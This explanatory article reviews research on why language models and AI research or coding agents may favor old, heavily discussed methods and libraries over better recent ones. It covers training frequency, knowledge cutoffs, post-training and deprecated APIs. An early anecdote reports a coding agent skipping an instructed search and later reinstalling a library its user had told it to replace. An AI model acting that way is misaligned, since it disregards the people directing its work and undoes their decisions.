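# Why AI research assistants may favor old, heavily discussed ideas over recent better ones

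## What is being claimed, and how could it be tested?

Language models are computer programs that learn to write by predicting words in an enormous body of existing text. Older and more famous ideas fill far more of that text than recent ones do. Scientists now use these models to find papers, choose methods, write code and plan experiments, and the worry is that a model may recommend a familiar idea when a newer one works better. This is hard to test because a recommendation of an old idea can have several causes, including that the old idea is right.

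*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), an account of four attempts to have AI agents produce machine learning papers, includes a small example. One project needed software for Hanabi, a cooperative card game used to study how artificial players coordinate. The coding agent was instructed to search for the most recent version of the library, but it skipped the search and installed version 0.5.2 of hanabi-learning-env, the standard library from Google's DeepMind, which is no longer maintained. DeepMind and Google Brain announced the library in 2019 in *A Cooperative Benchmark*, and ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the last change to its code to February 2023. Trehan and Chopra told the agent to use an alternative. When an unrelated error came up later, the agent blamed the unfamiliar library and reinstalled the old one.

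This is an anecdote, and Trehan and Chopra treat it as one, since they ran only a handful of projects and did not count how often the behavior occurred. They attribute the behavior to patterns memorized in training. That may be right, but a memorized default and an ordinary debugging mistake would look much the same to an observer.

The general claim is that when a model chooses a method, framing or result for research, it picks a common older option over a better recent one more often than competent researchers would, and that it does so because the older option is common in its training text. The claim would be wrong if there were no better recent option, if researchers made the same choice just as often, or if the model picked the older option for a reason unrelated to how much people have written about it. The claim matters most when the older idea is superseded, meaning that the field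 now recommends something else or that tests have shown something else to work better.

### Where a model's knowledge comes from

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function that takes in text and uses a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, to compute which words are likely to come next. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict words from a large body of text called the pretraining corpus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and gives the model its broad base of information. In post-training, developers adjust the model using sample answers, human judgments of which answers are better, and tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The finished model's stored knowledge is whatever it can recall without looking anything up.

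A model's stored knowledge ends at its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a page of technical documentation, gives two dates, one for the end of the training data and one for the point up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Anthropic lists a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2 and its three current sibling models, so in December 2026 their stored knowledge lacks about half a year of research.

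The usual way around the cutoff is retrieval, in which software searches for documents and gives them to the model while it answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or using the web, with little or no human oversight. An AI research agent is an agent that does a researcher's tasks, such as reading the literature, proposing a study, running the code and writing up the results. Retrieval helps such an agent only when it runs the search.

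### Four explanations for an old suggestion

Suppose a model recommends a ten-year-old method to someone who believes a newer one is better. The model may have a knowledge gap, meaning it doesn't know the newer method because that method appeared after the training cutoff or is rare in the training data. It may have a frequency preference, meaning it knows the better method but chooses the older one because it is common in the training data. The recommendation may also result from convergence, the tendency of repeated runs or different models to give the same few answers, whatever their age. Or the person may be mistaken, and the older method may still be the best for the job.

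| Explanation | What would point to it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | The newer idea appeared after the cutoff, or the model cannot describe it | The model describes the idea correctly when asked |
| Frequency preference | The model can explain the newer idea and its advantages, yet leaves it out until the prompt names it | The model's choices do not follow how common the options are in the corpus |
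| Convergence | Many runs return one answer even where several are equally good | The runs spread over many answers, even if nearly all of them are old |
| Sound choice | The old idea wins a direct comparison on the task at hand | A direct comparison favors the newer idea, or the field has dropped the old one |

More than one explanation can be true at once. A strong preference for frequently discussed ideas will by itself make runs converge, since each run leans toward the same common answer.

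It is hard to tell whether an idea predates a model's cutoff. *Dated Data* (2024) showed that a model's effective cutoff for a particular source can differ drastically from the date its developer reports, partly because dumps of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contain material that does not match the date on the dump. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, with questions about dated events and found that its reliable knowledge ended in September 2023. OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024, and the model itself gave September 2021 when asked. A method published in early 2024 would therefore predate the declared cutoff, but the model would have little reliable knowledge of it. A careless tester would mistake that gap for a preference for frequently discussed ideas.

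Words like "newest" can cause a related problem. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that the year a model associates with the present tense closely follows the cutoff of its pretraining data. If the prompt gives no date and the model doesn't search, a request for the newest method may well return the newest one as of that cutoff.

A safer test is to ask the model which option is best and then check which one it uses. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) did both with eight models and five programming projects, such as a low-latency trading platform, for which Python is a poor fit because it runs slowly. When asked to rank the best languages for each project, the models rarely put Python high and sometimes left it out. When asked to write the initial code, they used Python more than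 any other language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. A model's top recommendation was also the language it used most in only 7 of the 40.

Ignorance cannot explain that, because the models had just listed more suitable languages. Frequency may not explain it either, because ranking languages and sketching a program are different requests. A programmer who would build the real platform in C++ might also sketch it in Python. Twist and colleagues say that the mismatch does not reveal any particular internal failure. The models they tested also date from 2024 or earlier.

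Other experiments also find that models fail to act on what they know, in tasks where the right answer is not in dispute. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2, a family of small Google models, play a game with ten buttons whose rewards differed and were unknown to the model. Before each choice, the model read a record of earlier presses, to which the researchers had added up to a hundred repetitions of one button. The smallest model pressed the repeated button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, compared with 14% for the largest. The researchers call this frequency bias. It concerns repetition inside the prompt, whereas a frequency preference concerns repetition in the corpus, so the result is at best an analogy. The drop with size is a reason not to assume that large models behave like small ones.

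A second result from the same experiments applies more directly here. The models reasoned correctly about the game in 87% of cases, but in 64% of those cases they still took the greedy option, the best button among the few already tried. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reaches a similar view from agents moving through simple grid worlds. It finds that some failures arise from how an agent turns information into action, even when no information is missing. Its measurements do not identify the cause of any single failure.

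The easiest test is to name the newer idea in the prompt. If the model lacks knowledge of the idea, the name alone will help little, and the prompt will also need to describe it. If the model has that knowledge but did not mention the idea, the name may be enough to change its answer. If the old idea really is best, naming the newer one should not change the answer, and the model should be able to give a reason that an expert would accept.

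Trehan and Chopra suspect that training on human feedback rewards models for being agreeable, and an agreeable model may adopt whatever the user mentions. A proper test therefore names an inferior alternative as well as the better one. If the model switches to the inferior idea just as readily, its switch to the better one showed compliance, not judgment. The test can also mislead if the switch doesn't last. The Hanabi agent switched when the alternative was named, but only until the next error.

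Testing for convergence requires many runs of the same request and something to compare them with. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests and found that different models often produced nearly the same text. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models. In its best-known example, a request for a metaphor involving time, the answers reportedly fell into two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

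Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, followed by a long tail of rarer images, so the answers are concentrated even if they don't form two clusters. Their more damaging criticism is that the original study counted two answers as convergent above a certain similarity score, but between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas also passed that score because they answered the same request. The original study's pairs passed two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. But nobody had asked a group of people for metaphors about time, and perhaps most of them would also say a river.

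### Old, popular and worse are different things

The age, popularity and quality of a suggestion are separate properties, so a study that measures one has not measured the others. Much discussion of this subject confuses them by treating old suggestions as popular and popular ones as bad.

An old, popular software library can also be a good choice. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that the outside libraries models recommend have a median age of more than seven years, but are also widely used and well maintained, which is what a sensible engineer looks for. In tests by Twist and colleagues, models used pandas, a data-analysis library from 2010, in 58% of tasks and never used Polars, a 2020 alternative whose following on the code-sharing site GitHub was growing twice as fast. Growth in followers measures attention, so it doesn't show which library suits the task.

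Among methods, too, age is a poor guide to quality. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) cites work in which BERT, an older kind of language model, matched or beat GPT-style models at generating text, the task the newer models are known for. It also warns that researchers converge on methods labeled "state of the art" and pass over simpler ones that would fit their data better. In such cases the new, popular method is the worse choice, and an AI model that always chose the latest method would choose it.

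A widely accepted idea can be wrong. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* separates whether a finding is valid from whether a field has accepted it, and gives the belief that stress causes ulcers as an example of an accepted error. Old work can also be right but neglected. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* cites Gregor Mendel's experiments on plant hybrids and Karl Jansky's founding work in radio astronomy, which scientists overlooked because the results did not connect with anything they already accepted. A model trained on the botany of 1890 would have passed over Mendel's paper, which was by then more than twenty years old. Its fault would have been a preference for popular ideas rather than old ones.

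Any measure of popularity should also state the period it covers. On Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, the machine learning library TensorFlow has more total uses than its rival PyTorch, but *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows PyTorch overtaking it from late 2023. A corpus that includes code from all those years will therefore have a larger share of TensorFlow than code written today.

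Testing the claim requires an option that is newer, less discussed and better, like the working library that the Hanabi agent threw out. Dates and counts of mentions can establish the first two properties. To show that the option is better, a study needs outside evidence, such as a head-to-head trial, a revised guideline, or a notice from a library's maintainers that they have retired a function.

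### Researchers follow fame too

Even a model that reliably picks famous ideas over better ones might be doing no worse than the people it assists. Biology offers an example of the same habit. In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) examined 148 studies that measured the activity of thousands of genes at once. The experiments flagged 18,295 genes in total, but the studies' titles and abstracts mentioned only 161 of them, and these were far better known than the rest. Across biomedicine, papers on less popular genes have tended to collect more citations since 2001, so fear of being ignored does not justify favoring the famous ones.

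Some of the favoritism has a reasonable basis. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* finds that heavily studied genes tend to be evolutionarily older and active in more tissues, which can make them easier to work with. Habit also plays a part. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* quotes an earlier finding that researchers' favorite kinases, a family of enzymes, have stayed the same for decades with few exceptions.

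So every test needs a human baseline that shows what researchers choose on the same task. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes one. It gave AI agents the literature of a research field up to the end of 2025, had them write research proposals, and compared the proposals with papers the field published in 2026. One measure pairs each document with its closest counterpart in the other set and computes the share of references they have in common. In the field of machine learning systems, proposals by Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 4% when the agent was given only a description of the field as guidance. The human papers, scored against each other, reached only 21%, so the model is still far behind, but by about 17 points rather than 96. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, since researchers who published in August 2026 could read months of work that the agents could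 not.

A human baseline shows whether a model is more conservative than researchers, but not whether the researchers chose well. Liu (2026), in *Recognition is not taste*, objects to training AI systems on citations and review scores for this reason. These signals reflect what a community has already rewarded, and scientists lean toward tradition because new directions are risky and don't reliably succeed. Tests therefore need to measure agreement with researchers separately from success on the task. An assistant that recommended only the 161 famous genes would match the published abstracts perfectly but miss nearly everything else the experiments had flagged.

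## Why would training on text favor what is written about most?

A language model learns by imitating text, so it is more likely to bring up ideas that people write about often. Controlled training experiments support two parts of this explanation by showing that models roughly reproduce the frequencies in their training text and learn rarely mentioned facts poorly. Counts of real training data show that older material dominates it. Human ratings and unpublished failures may add to the effect, but the evidence for those is mostly indirect.

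### Copying the frequencies in the corpus

During pretraining, a language model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token actually comes next.

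Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents that recommend a method for some task, of which 900 recommend Old and 100 recommend New. If the model gives New a probability of p, its average loss is −0.1 log p − 0.9 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.1. A model that learned only these counts would recommend Old 90% of the time.

Now suppose that 100 of the documents come from the latest year, and 80 of those recommend New. Opinion in the field has shifted, but the total doesn't show it, because 880 of the 900 earlier documents recommend Old. A model that takes the date into account would give New a probability of 80% for the latest year. Training encourages models to use dates wherever documents carry them. In this example, using the year cuts the lowest possible loss from 0.47 to 0.21 bits per recommendation. But people asking for advice rarely state the date. If the model then weights each year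 by its amount of text, it again gives Old a probability of 90%.

Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, showed that small models can learn to use dates in this way. They trained models on invented biographies of people whose employers and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. When the records were shuffled, the models learned to use the year to tell conflicting facts apart. When each person's records were in chronological order, the models did best on whatever they had seen most recently and poorly on other years.

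Turning probabilities into answers can widen Old's lead. Before picking each token, software raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, and Old's share rises to 98.8%. Always choosing the most likely answer raises it to 100%.

| How the answer is picked | Old's share if the model ignores dates | Old's share if it uses the latest year |
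|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the probabilities | 90% | 20% |
| At temperature 0.5 | 98.8% | 5.9% |
| Always the likeliest | 100% | 0% |

Sharpening increases the lead of whichever method is already ahead, whether old or new, and it also adds to convergence. The exact figures would differ in a real model, which chooses one token at a time and can mention both methods.

Training on text does not always lead a model to favor the better method. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When all the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, correctness gave no advantage. The correct solution received between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability, depending on the model's size, whereas pure frequency matching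 would have given it 50%. The shortfall arose mostly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. When the errors were random, the correct solution did gain an edge, receiving 59% of the probability in the largest of these models.

An outdated method is more like the consistent rule, since many people describe it the same way and it often works. But the analogy has limits. Krestnikov's largest model in this comparison had 86 million parameters (weights), which is tiny by current standards, and the correct answer gained some advantage over a different consistent rule. The main comparison also used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so it did not test a 900-to-100 imbalance.

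For larger models, the evidence is correlational. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) studied OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish all of the training data. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens of text, then asked two OLMo models which of two names was more popular. They ranked the names by each model's answers and compared the rankings with the counts. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

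Those correlations are partly a result of the study's design. Mozafari and colleagues kept only the 200 most and 200 least mentioned names of each type, and almost any sensible measure would separate those two groups. The larger model's correlation was 0.51 within the most mentioned group and 0.31 within the least mentioned. The researchers also conclude that the judgments follow the training data more closely than they follow real popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. But they correlated the training data with the judgments and with page views, and never correlated the judgments with page views.

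A model shows a preference for famous names if fame affects its choices where it should not, and correctly calling a famous name popular is not evidence of that. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) comes closer to testing this, since it studies multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is often less popular than the wrong ones. Across 22 models, a name's page views had an average correlation of 0.70 with the probability the model gave that name when no question was asked. So popular names have an advantage before the model sees the question.

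### Recent ideas have had less time to collect text

Documents about an idea accumulate for as long as people write about it. If two methods each attract 100 documents a year, a ten-year-old method has 1,000 by the training cutoff and a one-year-old method has 100, even though they now get equal attention. Old recommendations also persist in medical reviews, for instance, which remain online and in training corpora after newer reviews replace them.

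Training text can mention older years more often than recent ones. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* counted phrases such as "In 2008" in samples of OLMo2's open pretraining data, which runs to 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first and larger stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second.

*Dated Data* traced the same problem in the data behind RedPajama, an open model from 2023. Its developers included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but over 80% of the Wikipedia text in the whole corpus came from versions from before 2023. The old copies came from web archives, and the software for removing duplicates missed many that differed only slightly. As a result, the model was best at predicting the articles as they stood in mid-2019. *Set the Clock* (2024) found a similar lag in answers to questions. Llama 2, a Meta model with a 2022 cutoff, mostly answered with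 knowledge from earlier years, such as 2019.

*Dated Data* includes a comparison that comes close to an experiment. The Pile, a training corpus, contains three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and models trained on it match the March 2020 articles best. A second version of one of these models, Pythia, was trained on the same corpus with the duplicates removed, and it best matched articles from an earlier date. Changing how often the newer text appeared therefore changed which version of the facts the model reflected.

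These are old models, and current ones have information about recent events. *FinCutBench* (2026), which uses financial questions to find a model's knowledge cutoff, put Claude Haiku 5.5's at June 2026, the date Anthropic states. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge also reached June 2026, two months past OpenAI's stated date. But a cutoff doesn't show how much a model learned about the final year, or whether it uses that knowledge when nobody asks about the date.

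### Models learn rarely mentioned facts poorly

A model can also favor an older method over a new one because it barely learned the new one. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents, and the study reports both correlational and causal evidence for the link. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the study estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to become competitive on questions with few such documents.

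Later work found the same pattern. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested how well 38 models recalled scholarly references, checking more than 8,900 in all. Recall followed an S-shaped curve in a combination of the logarithm of model size and the logarithm of how much the training data covered the topic. Together, these explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families. A larger model can therefore make up for thinner coverage, and recall can go from poor to good over a fairly narrow range of the combined measure. One model may recall a very new method poorly while its successor recalls it well.

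Partial knowledge is common too. In July 2025, Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34 and replaced about 10,000 communes and wards with 3,321 new ones. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the change. Four models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, could name the new province for 68% to 84% of the places whose province had disappeared, but the new ward for at most 4% of the renamed wards. This is probably because the province mergers made national news, while few people wrote about any one ward. A research model might likewise know the name of a new method but little about how to run it, which could lead it to recommend a method it can describe in full instead.

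### Known facts that lose by default

So far, the explanation could be mostly ignorance. The Vietnamese test also separates ignorance from preference by posing the same question in several ways. At least 20 of the 67 models had learned of the reform, meaning that they gave the new province for at least half of the affected places when the question mentioned the reform. With a plain question, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question raised that share to as much as 100%.

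The old answers were not always misleading, since Claude Fable 5.1 usually gave the old province and then mentioned the change. The questions also named districts that no longer exist, which may have prompted the models to answer with the old provinces. Phan and Nguyen checked this by using wards' new names and leaving out the abolished districts. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then mostly put the new province first, so the wording explains much of their behavior. It doesn't explain the behavior of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform. Phan and Nguyen suggest that the abundance of older text is the cause, but they did not measure any training data.

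Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for the same effect inside models. They took 8,746 changes of office, such as a company replacing its chief executive, and tested four open models that had only been pretrained. In 4% to 10% of the changes whose newer name a model could produce, the model favored the older name by default but the newer one when given a date. In most of these cases, copying the model's internal activity at a single layer from the dated question into the undated one switched the answer to the newer name. This is causal evidence that the model contained the newer name even when it favored the older one. It remains a hypothesis that the model favored the older name because it was more frequent in the training text, and Hossain and colleagues tested this only indirectly.

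The default would do little harm if models took every undated question to be about today. To do that, a model must know the current year and apply it when choosing an answer. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tested these two abilities separately. One test asked the model for the current year. The other had it continue phrases such as "In 2021 there", where "was" treats the year as past and "will" treats it as future. The year at which the past tense stops being more likely shows which year the model implicitly treats as the present.

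The researchers then used the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question, to tell a small OLMo2 model that it was a different year, trying 351 years between 1900 and 2250. The model stated the assigned year 94.6% of the time, but its verbs implied that year only 1.7% of the time, and the year they implied always stayed between 2019 and 2030. The gap was smaller in some larger models. Qwen3.5-27B, an Alibaba model, always stated the assigned year and shifted its verbs to match in 53% of cases, the best result for verbs among the twelve models compared. Editing the weights could change either the stated year or the year implied by the verbs, but no edit changed both.

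Choosing a verb is very different from choosing a research method, so this result supports the explanation only by analogy. The Vietnamese test is a closer comparison. With step-by-step reasoning turned off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers. Putting a date in the question itself worked better. When models also reasoned before answering, an "as of" date in the question eliminated the old-only answers for seven of the eight models tested. Models therefore don't always use a date they are given, and some developers supply it only in the system prompt.

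### How post-training could narrow the choice

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes typicality bias, a suspected flaw in the human judgments used for post-training, in which raters systematically prefer familiar text to new alternatives. This explanation motivated Verbalized Sampling, a 2025 method that asks a model for several answers and their probabilities.

Such training commonly rewards answers that raters like and penalizes the model for moving away from its pretrained probabilities. To estimate how large the effect could be, suppose raters consider Old and New equally good but give a small bonus for familiarity, proportional to the logarithm of an answer's pretrained probability. The model then maximizes its reward, net of the penalty, by raising each pretrained probability to a power greater than one and rescaling, just as a low temperature does. If the bonus and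 the penalty are equally strong, the power is two, and Old's 90% again becomes 98.8%. Here the sharpening is in the model's weights, so leaving the temperature at one doesn't undo it.

Post-trained models write more uniformly, and ratings are probably only part of the cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models, Think and Instruct, through the same sequence of training stages. The Think models lost 62% of their diversity in the first stage, when they were only imitating sample answers, before any answers had been compared. The study attributes this loss to the samples, which came from two other models. The Instruct models lost 38% in that stage, and their diversity fell sharply in the next, which used preferences between answers.

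Developers increasingly use models instead of people as judges, but a second finding counts against a feedback loop in which each new judge rewards more typical text than the last. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favors predictable writing when judging.

None of this measures whether post-training favors old or famous ideas. A drop in diversity scores is evidence that answers have become more alike. A rater may prefer a familiar style of prose and have no opinion on the method it describes. Raters who prefer familiar wording may also prefer familiar research ideas, but that is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a rater who has never heard of a method can't easily tell that it is better.

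### Failures leave little text behind

Researchers in mathematics and other fields write up what worked far more often than what didn't. Suppose scientists have tried Old 1,000 times and it worked 30% of the time, while they have tried New 100 times and it worked 80% of the time. If they publish only successes, the corpus contains 300 reports in favor of Old and 80 in favor of New. In a model's training data, Old would then appear to have almost four times as much support as New, and the 700 failures that would correct this impression would be missing.

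This step is the least tested. The nearest evidence concerns corrections rather than failures. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and then, partway through, replaced every statement of a fact with a new version. The models gave the new answer when they had to produce one, but accepted both the old and new answers when they had to judge whether a statement was true. Real updates are usually weaker, because new information appears alongside the old without explicitly retracting it. For example, a paper introducing New may never mention that Old is no longer a good choice.

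### What works against the preference

Larger models learn more rare facts, so they have fewer knowledge gaps, but they don't clearly rely less on how often something appears in the training text. Mozafari and colleagues found that the larger model's popularity rankings matched the training counts more closely than the smaller model's did. Among the four models that Hossain and colleagues studied, the smallest had the lowest rate of facts that were known but lost out to other answers, though the models also differed in ways other than size. A model can only pass over a method that it knows, so increasing its size may at first replace some knowledge gaps with a preference for frequently discussed methods.

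Successive Claude models fit that sequence. Of the 13 releases that Phan and Nguyen tested, the four oldest lacked information about the Vietnamese reform. The nine later ones had it, but seven of them gave the new province alone in answer to at most 10% of plain questions. The other two, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, did so about half the time. These releases differ in much more than size, so the improvement can't be credited to any one change.

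Developers can also give newer text more weight. In the worked example, counting each document from the latest year three times would raise New's share only from 10% to about 22%. New would lead in undated answers only if each of those documents counted more than fourteen times. Changing the order of training may be cheaper. OLMo2's second pretraining stage used a smaller, selected set of documents, and the current-year study found that this stage moved the year implied by the models' verbs forward by two years, from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger.

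Training that favors recent text can make a model forget older material. The chronologically trained models in Zhao and Zhu's experiments needed 27% to 58% fewer steps to learn a new fact, but they did poorly on earlier years. Zhao and Zhu propose ordering the training text to protect facts that rarely change while keeping the rest easy to update. To apply this to research methods, someone would first have to decide which old ideas are stable and which have been superseded.

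Training on tasks with checkable results rewards success instead of resemblance to the corpus. Suppose a model starts by using Old 90% of the time and New 10% of the time, and that Old passes an automatic test 30% of the time and New 80%, as above. If each round of training keeps only the successful attempts and teaches the model to match their proportions, New rises to 23% after one round, 44% after two and 68% after three. The initial imbalance slows this process but doesn't stop it, as long as the model sometimes tries New.

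When both methods pass, however, the test gives no reason to switch, and training can strengthen whichever correct approach was already common. Something similar happened in the diversity study on grade-school mathematics problems, where reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass the test, removed 37% of the pretrained model's diversity in the Instruct line. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* attributes the loss to probability concentrating on the dominant correct strategy. New can gain only if the test measures what makes it better, such as its speed or its accuracy on cases where Old fails.

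## Do coding assistants write outdated code?

Outdated code is easier to identify than outdated ideas in most fields, because software library maintainers announce when they replace a function. Models write outdated code, especially when the surrounding code is old or when they rely on memory for something they could look up. Current coding agents avoid much of this problem by running commands that fetch the latest version of a library, but they still choose old versions where no such command exists.

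A library's application programming interface (API) is the set of functions it offers to other programs, including their names and the inputs they accept. When maintainers deprecate a function, they keep it working for a while but advise against using it, and they usually name a replacement. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, did this with a function that counts the ways to choose some items from a larger set:

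```python
# Before
scipy.misc.comb(5, 2)

# After
scipy.special.comb(5, 2)
```

Both lines return 10 as long as SciPy includes both functions. Once the maintainers remove the old one, the first line causes an error.

### Old code leads to old functions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, were the first to study how often models use deprecated functions. They collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries, then searched public repositories for code that called one or the other. They cut off each piece of code just before the call and had seven models write the next line. This gave 28,125 prompts, 9,022 from code that used a deprecated function and 19,103 from code that used a replacement. The models ranged from one with 350 million parameters to GPT-3.5.

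Only 9% to 23% of completions called the deprecated function or its replacement; the rest called other functions. When the models called one of the two, they chose the deprecated function 70% to 90% of the time in old code, but only 9% to 18% of the time in current code. The study's combined rate of 25% to 38% is less informative because it depends on how many prompts of each kind the researchers collected. GPT-3.5's combined rate was 37%, but would have been about 52% if old and current code had counted equally.

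The surrounding code matters so much because the model's prediction depends on it, and old code differs from current code in more than a single function call. Their variable names and function calls had an average overlap of only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. In old code, the six open models gave the deprecated function a higher probability than its replacement, and in current code they did the reverse. The models could therefore produce either function, depending on the surrounding code.

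A model is often right to follow the surrounding code, because a project on an old release of a library may not have the new function, and a programmer joining the project would normally match the existing code. The study's design means that the original programmers used the deprecated function in all of the old code and none of the current code. The models used deprecated functions somewhat less than the programmers did in old code and somewhat more in current code, and only the excess in current code is clearly a fault.

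The same study gives reason to doubt that frequency alone explains the results. In the code the researchers collected, deprecated functions were almost as common as their replacements for two machine learning libraries, scikit-learn (985 against 1,197) and PyTorch (4,726 against 6,406). Yet the models used deprecated functions less than 20% of the time for scikit-learn and about 50% to 70% of the time for PyTorch. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out that PyTorch had moved many functions to a new location without changing how programmers use them, as when `torch.lstsq` became `torch.linalg.lstsq`. The surrounding code then gives few clues about which name to use. This explanation doesn't fit every library, and the counts are only a stand-in for the models' training data.

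### What models know about newer versions

A model can't be expected to use a new function that wasn't in its training data. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *When LLMs Lag Behind*. They gathered 270 changes (45 deprecations, 128 modified functions and 97 new ones) from library versions released after December 2023, later than the training cutoffs of the 11 models they tested. Each prompt described a change and asked for an example of the updated function. In half of the comparison, the prompt also included the function's full documentation.

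With only the description, 75% of the answers made some use of the update, and 43% of those ran. With the documentation, these figures rose to 93% and 66%. Multiplying them suggests that the share of answers that both used the update and ran rose from about 32% to about 62%. Many of the remaining failures had little to do with old habits. In the best setup, which also told the models to reason first and check their own code, only 195 of 2,970 answers ignored the update. In 16% of those 195, or about 1% of all answers, the models used just the old function. Another 42% of the 195 left out what the update required, and some of these may also have been old habits. Together, the two groups make up less than 4% of all answers.

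When given a direct description of the change, even these older models usually tried the new function, but they often failed to use it correctly. Most of the models were small, with 34 billion parameters or fewer.

In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the harder problem of knowing several versions of one library at once. They traced every public function through 29 releases of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, and separated the stable functions from those that maintainers had added, removed or changed. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to fill in missing calls in real code, name a function from its description, and recall the exact inputs a function accepted in a given release. The models had no tools and, in the main tests, no step-by-step reasoning.

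GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 out of 100 on stable functions and 86.1 on changing ones, while Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3 and 82.4. Scores on stable functions were about the same for every release, but scores on changing functions fell as releases became more recent. Cipollone and colleagues report that the models' cutoff dates do not explain this decline. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models scored higher overall, but their scores declined at the same rate. Step-by-step reasoning raised the scores of three models but did not close the gap between stable and changing functions.

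Stating the library's version in the prompt did not help either. Adding a description of the missing function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. But the description also revealed which function the programmer wanted, so the gain is weaker evidence for providing documentation than it seems.

Part of the gap is missing knowledge, as when a model can't list a function's inputs on request. When the models chose a wrong function, they rarely chose one missing from the requested release. They more often chose another real function from the same library or invented one. Cipollone and colleagues say the models fall back on common functions that work in most versions, but did not count how often those functions appear in any training corpus. If so, limited knowledge could lead to a preference for familiar code.

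### Keeping an old library when a newer one is known

Coding assistants sometimes choose an outdated library. *Can LLMs Keep Up with Library Changes?* (Lin, Liu and Bao, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 667 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The accepted answer to each question used one of 20 libraries that developers have since been replacing. When a model used either the old library or a known replacement, it chose the replacement 69% to 78% of the time.

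Results varied widely between libraries. Models chose the replacement 86% to 96% of the time when the old library had gone unmaintained for years, but only 52% to 62% when it was still maintained. One of the worst cases was pytz, a time zone library. Python has included its own time zone module, zoneinfo, since version 3.9, yet GPT-4o used a replacement for pytz in only 3% of the relevant answers.

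The researchers then added to the prompt that pytz was deprecated, without naming a replacement. GPT-4o's rate went from 3% to 100%, and three of the other four models reached at least 97%. Those models must already have learned a replacement, so missing information doesn't explain their first answers. A preference for frequently seen options would produce this pattern, and pytz remains common in older code, but the researchers did not measure how common it was in the training data.

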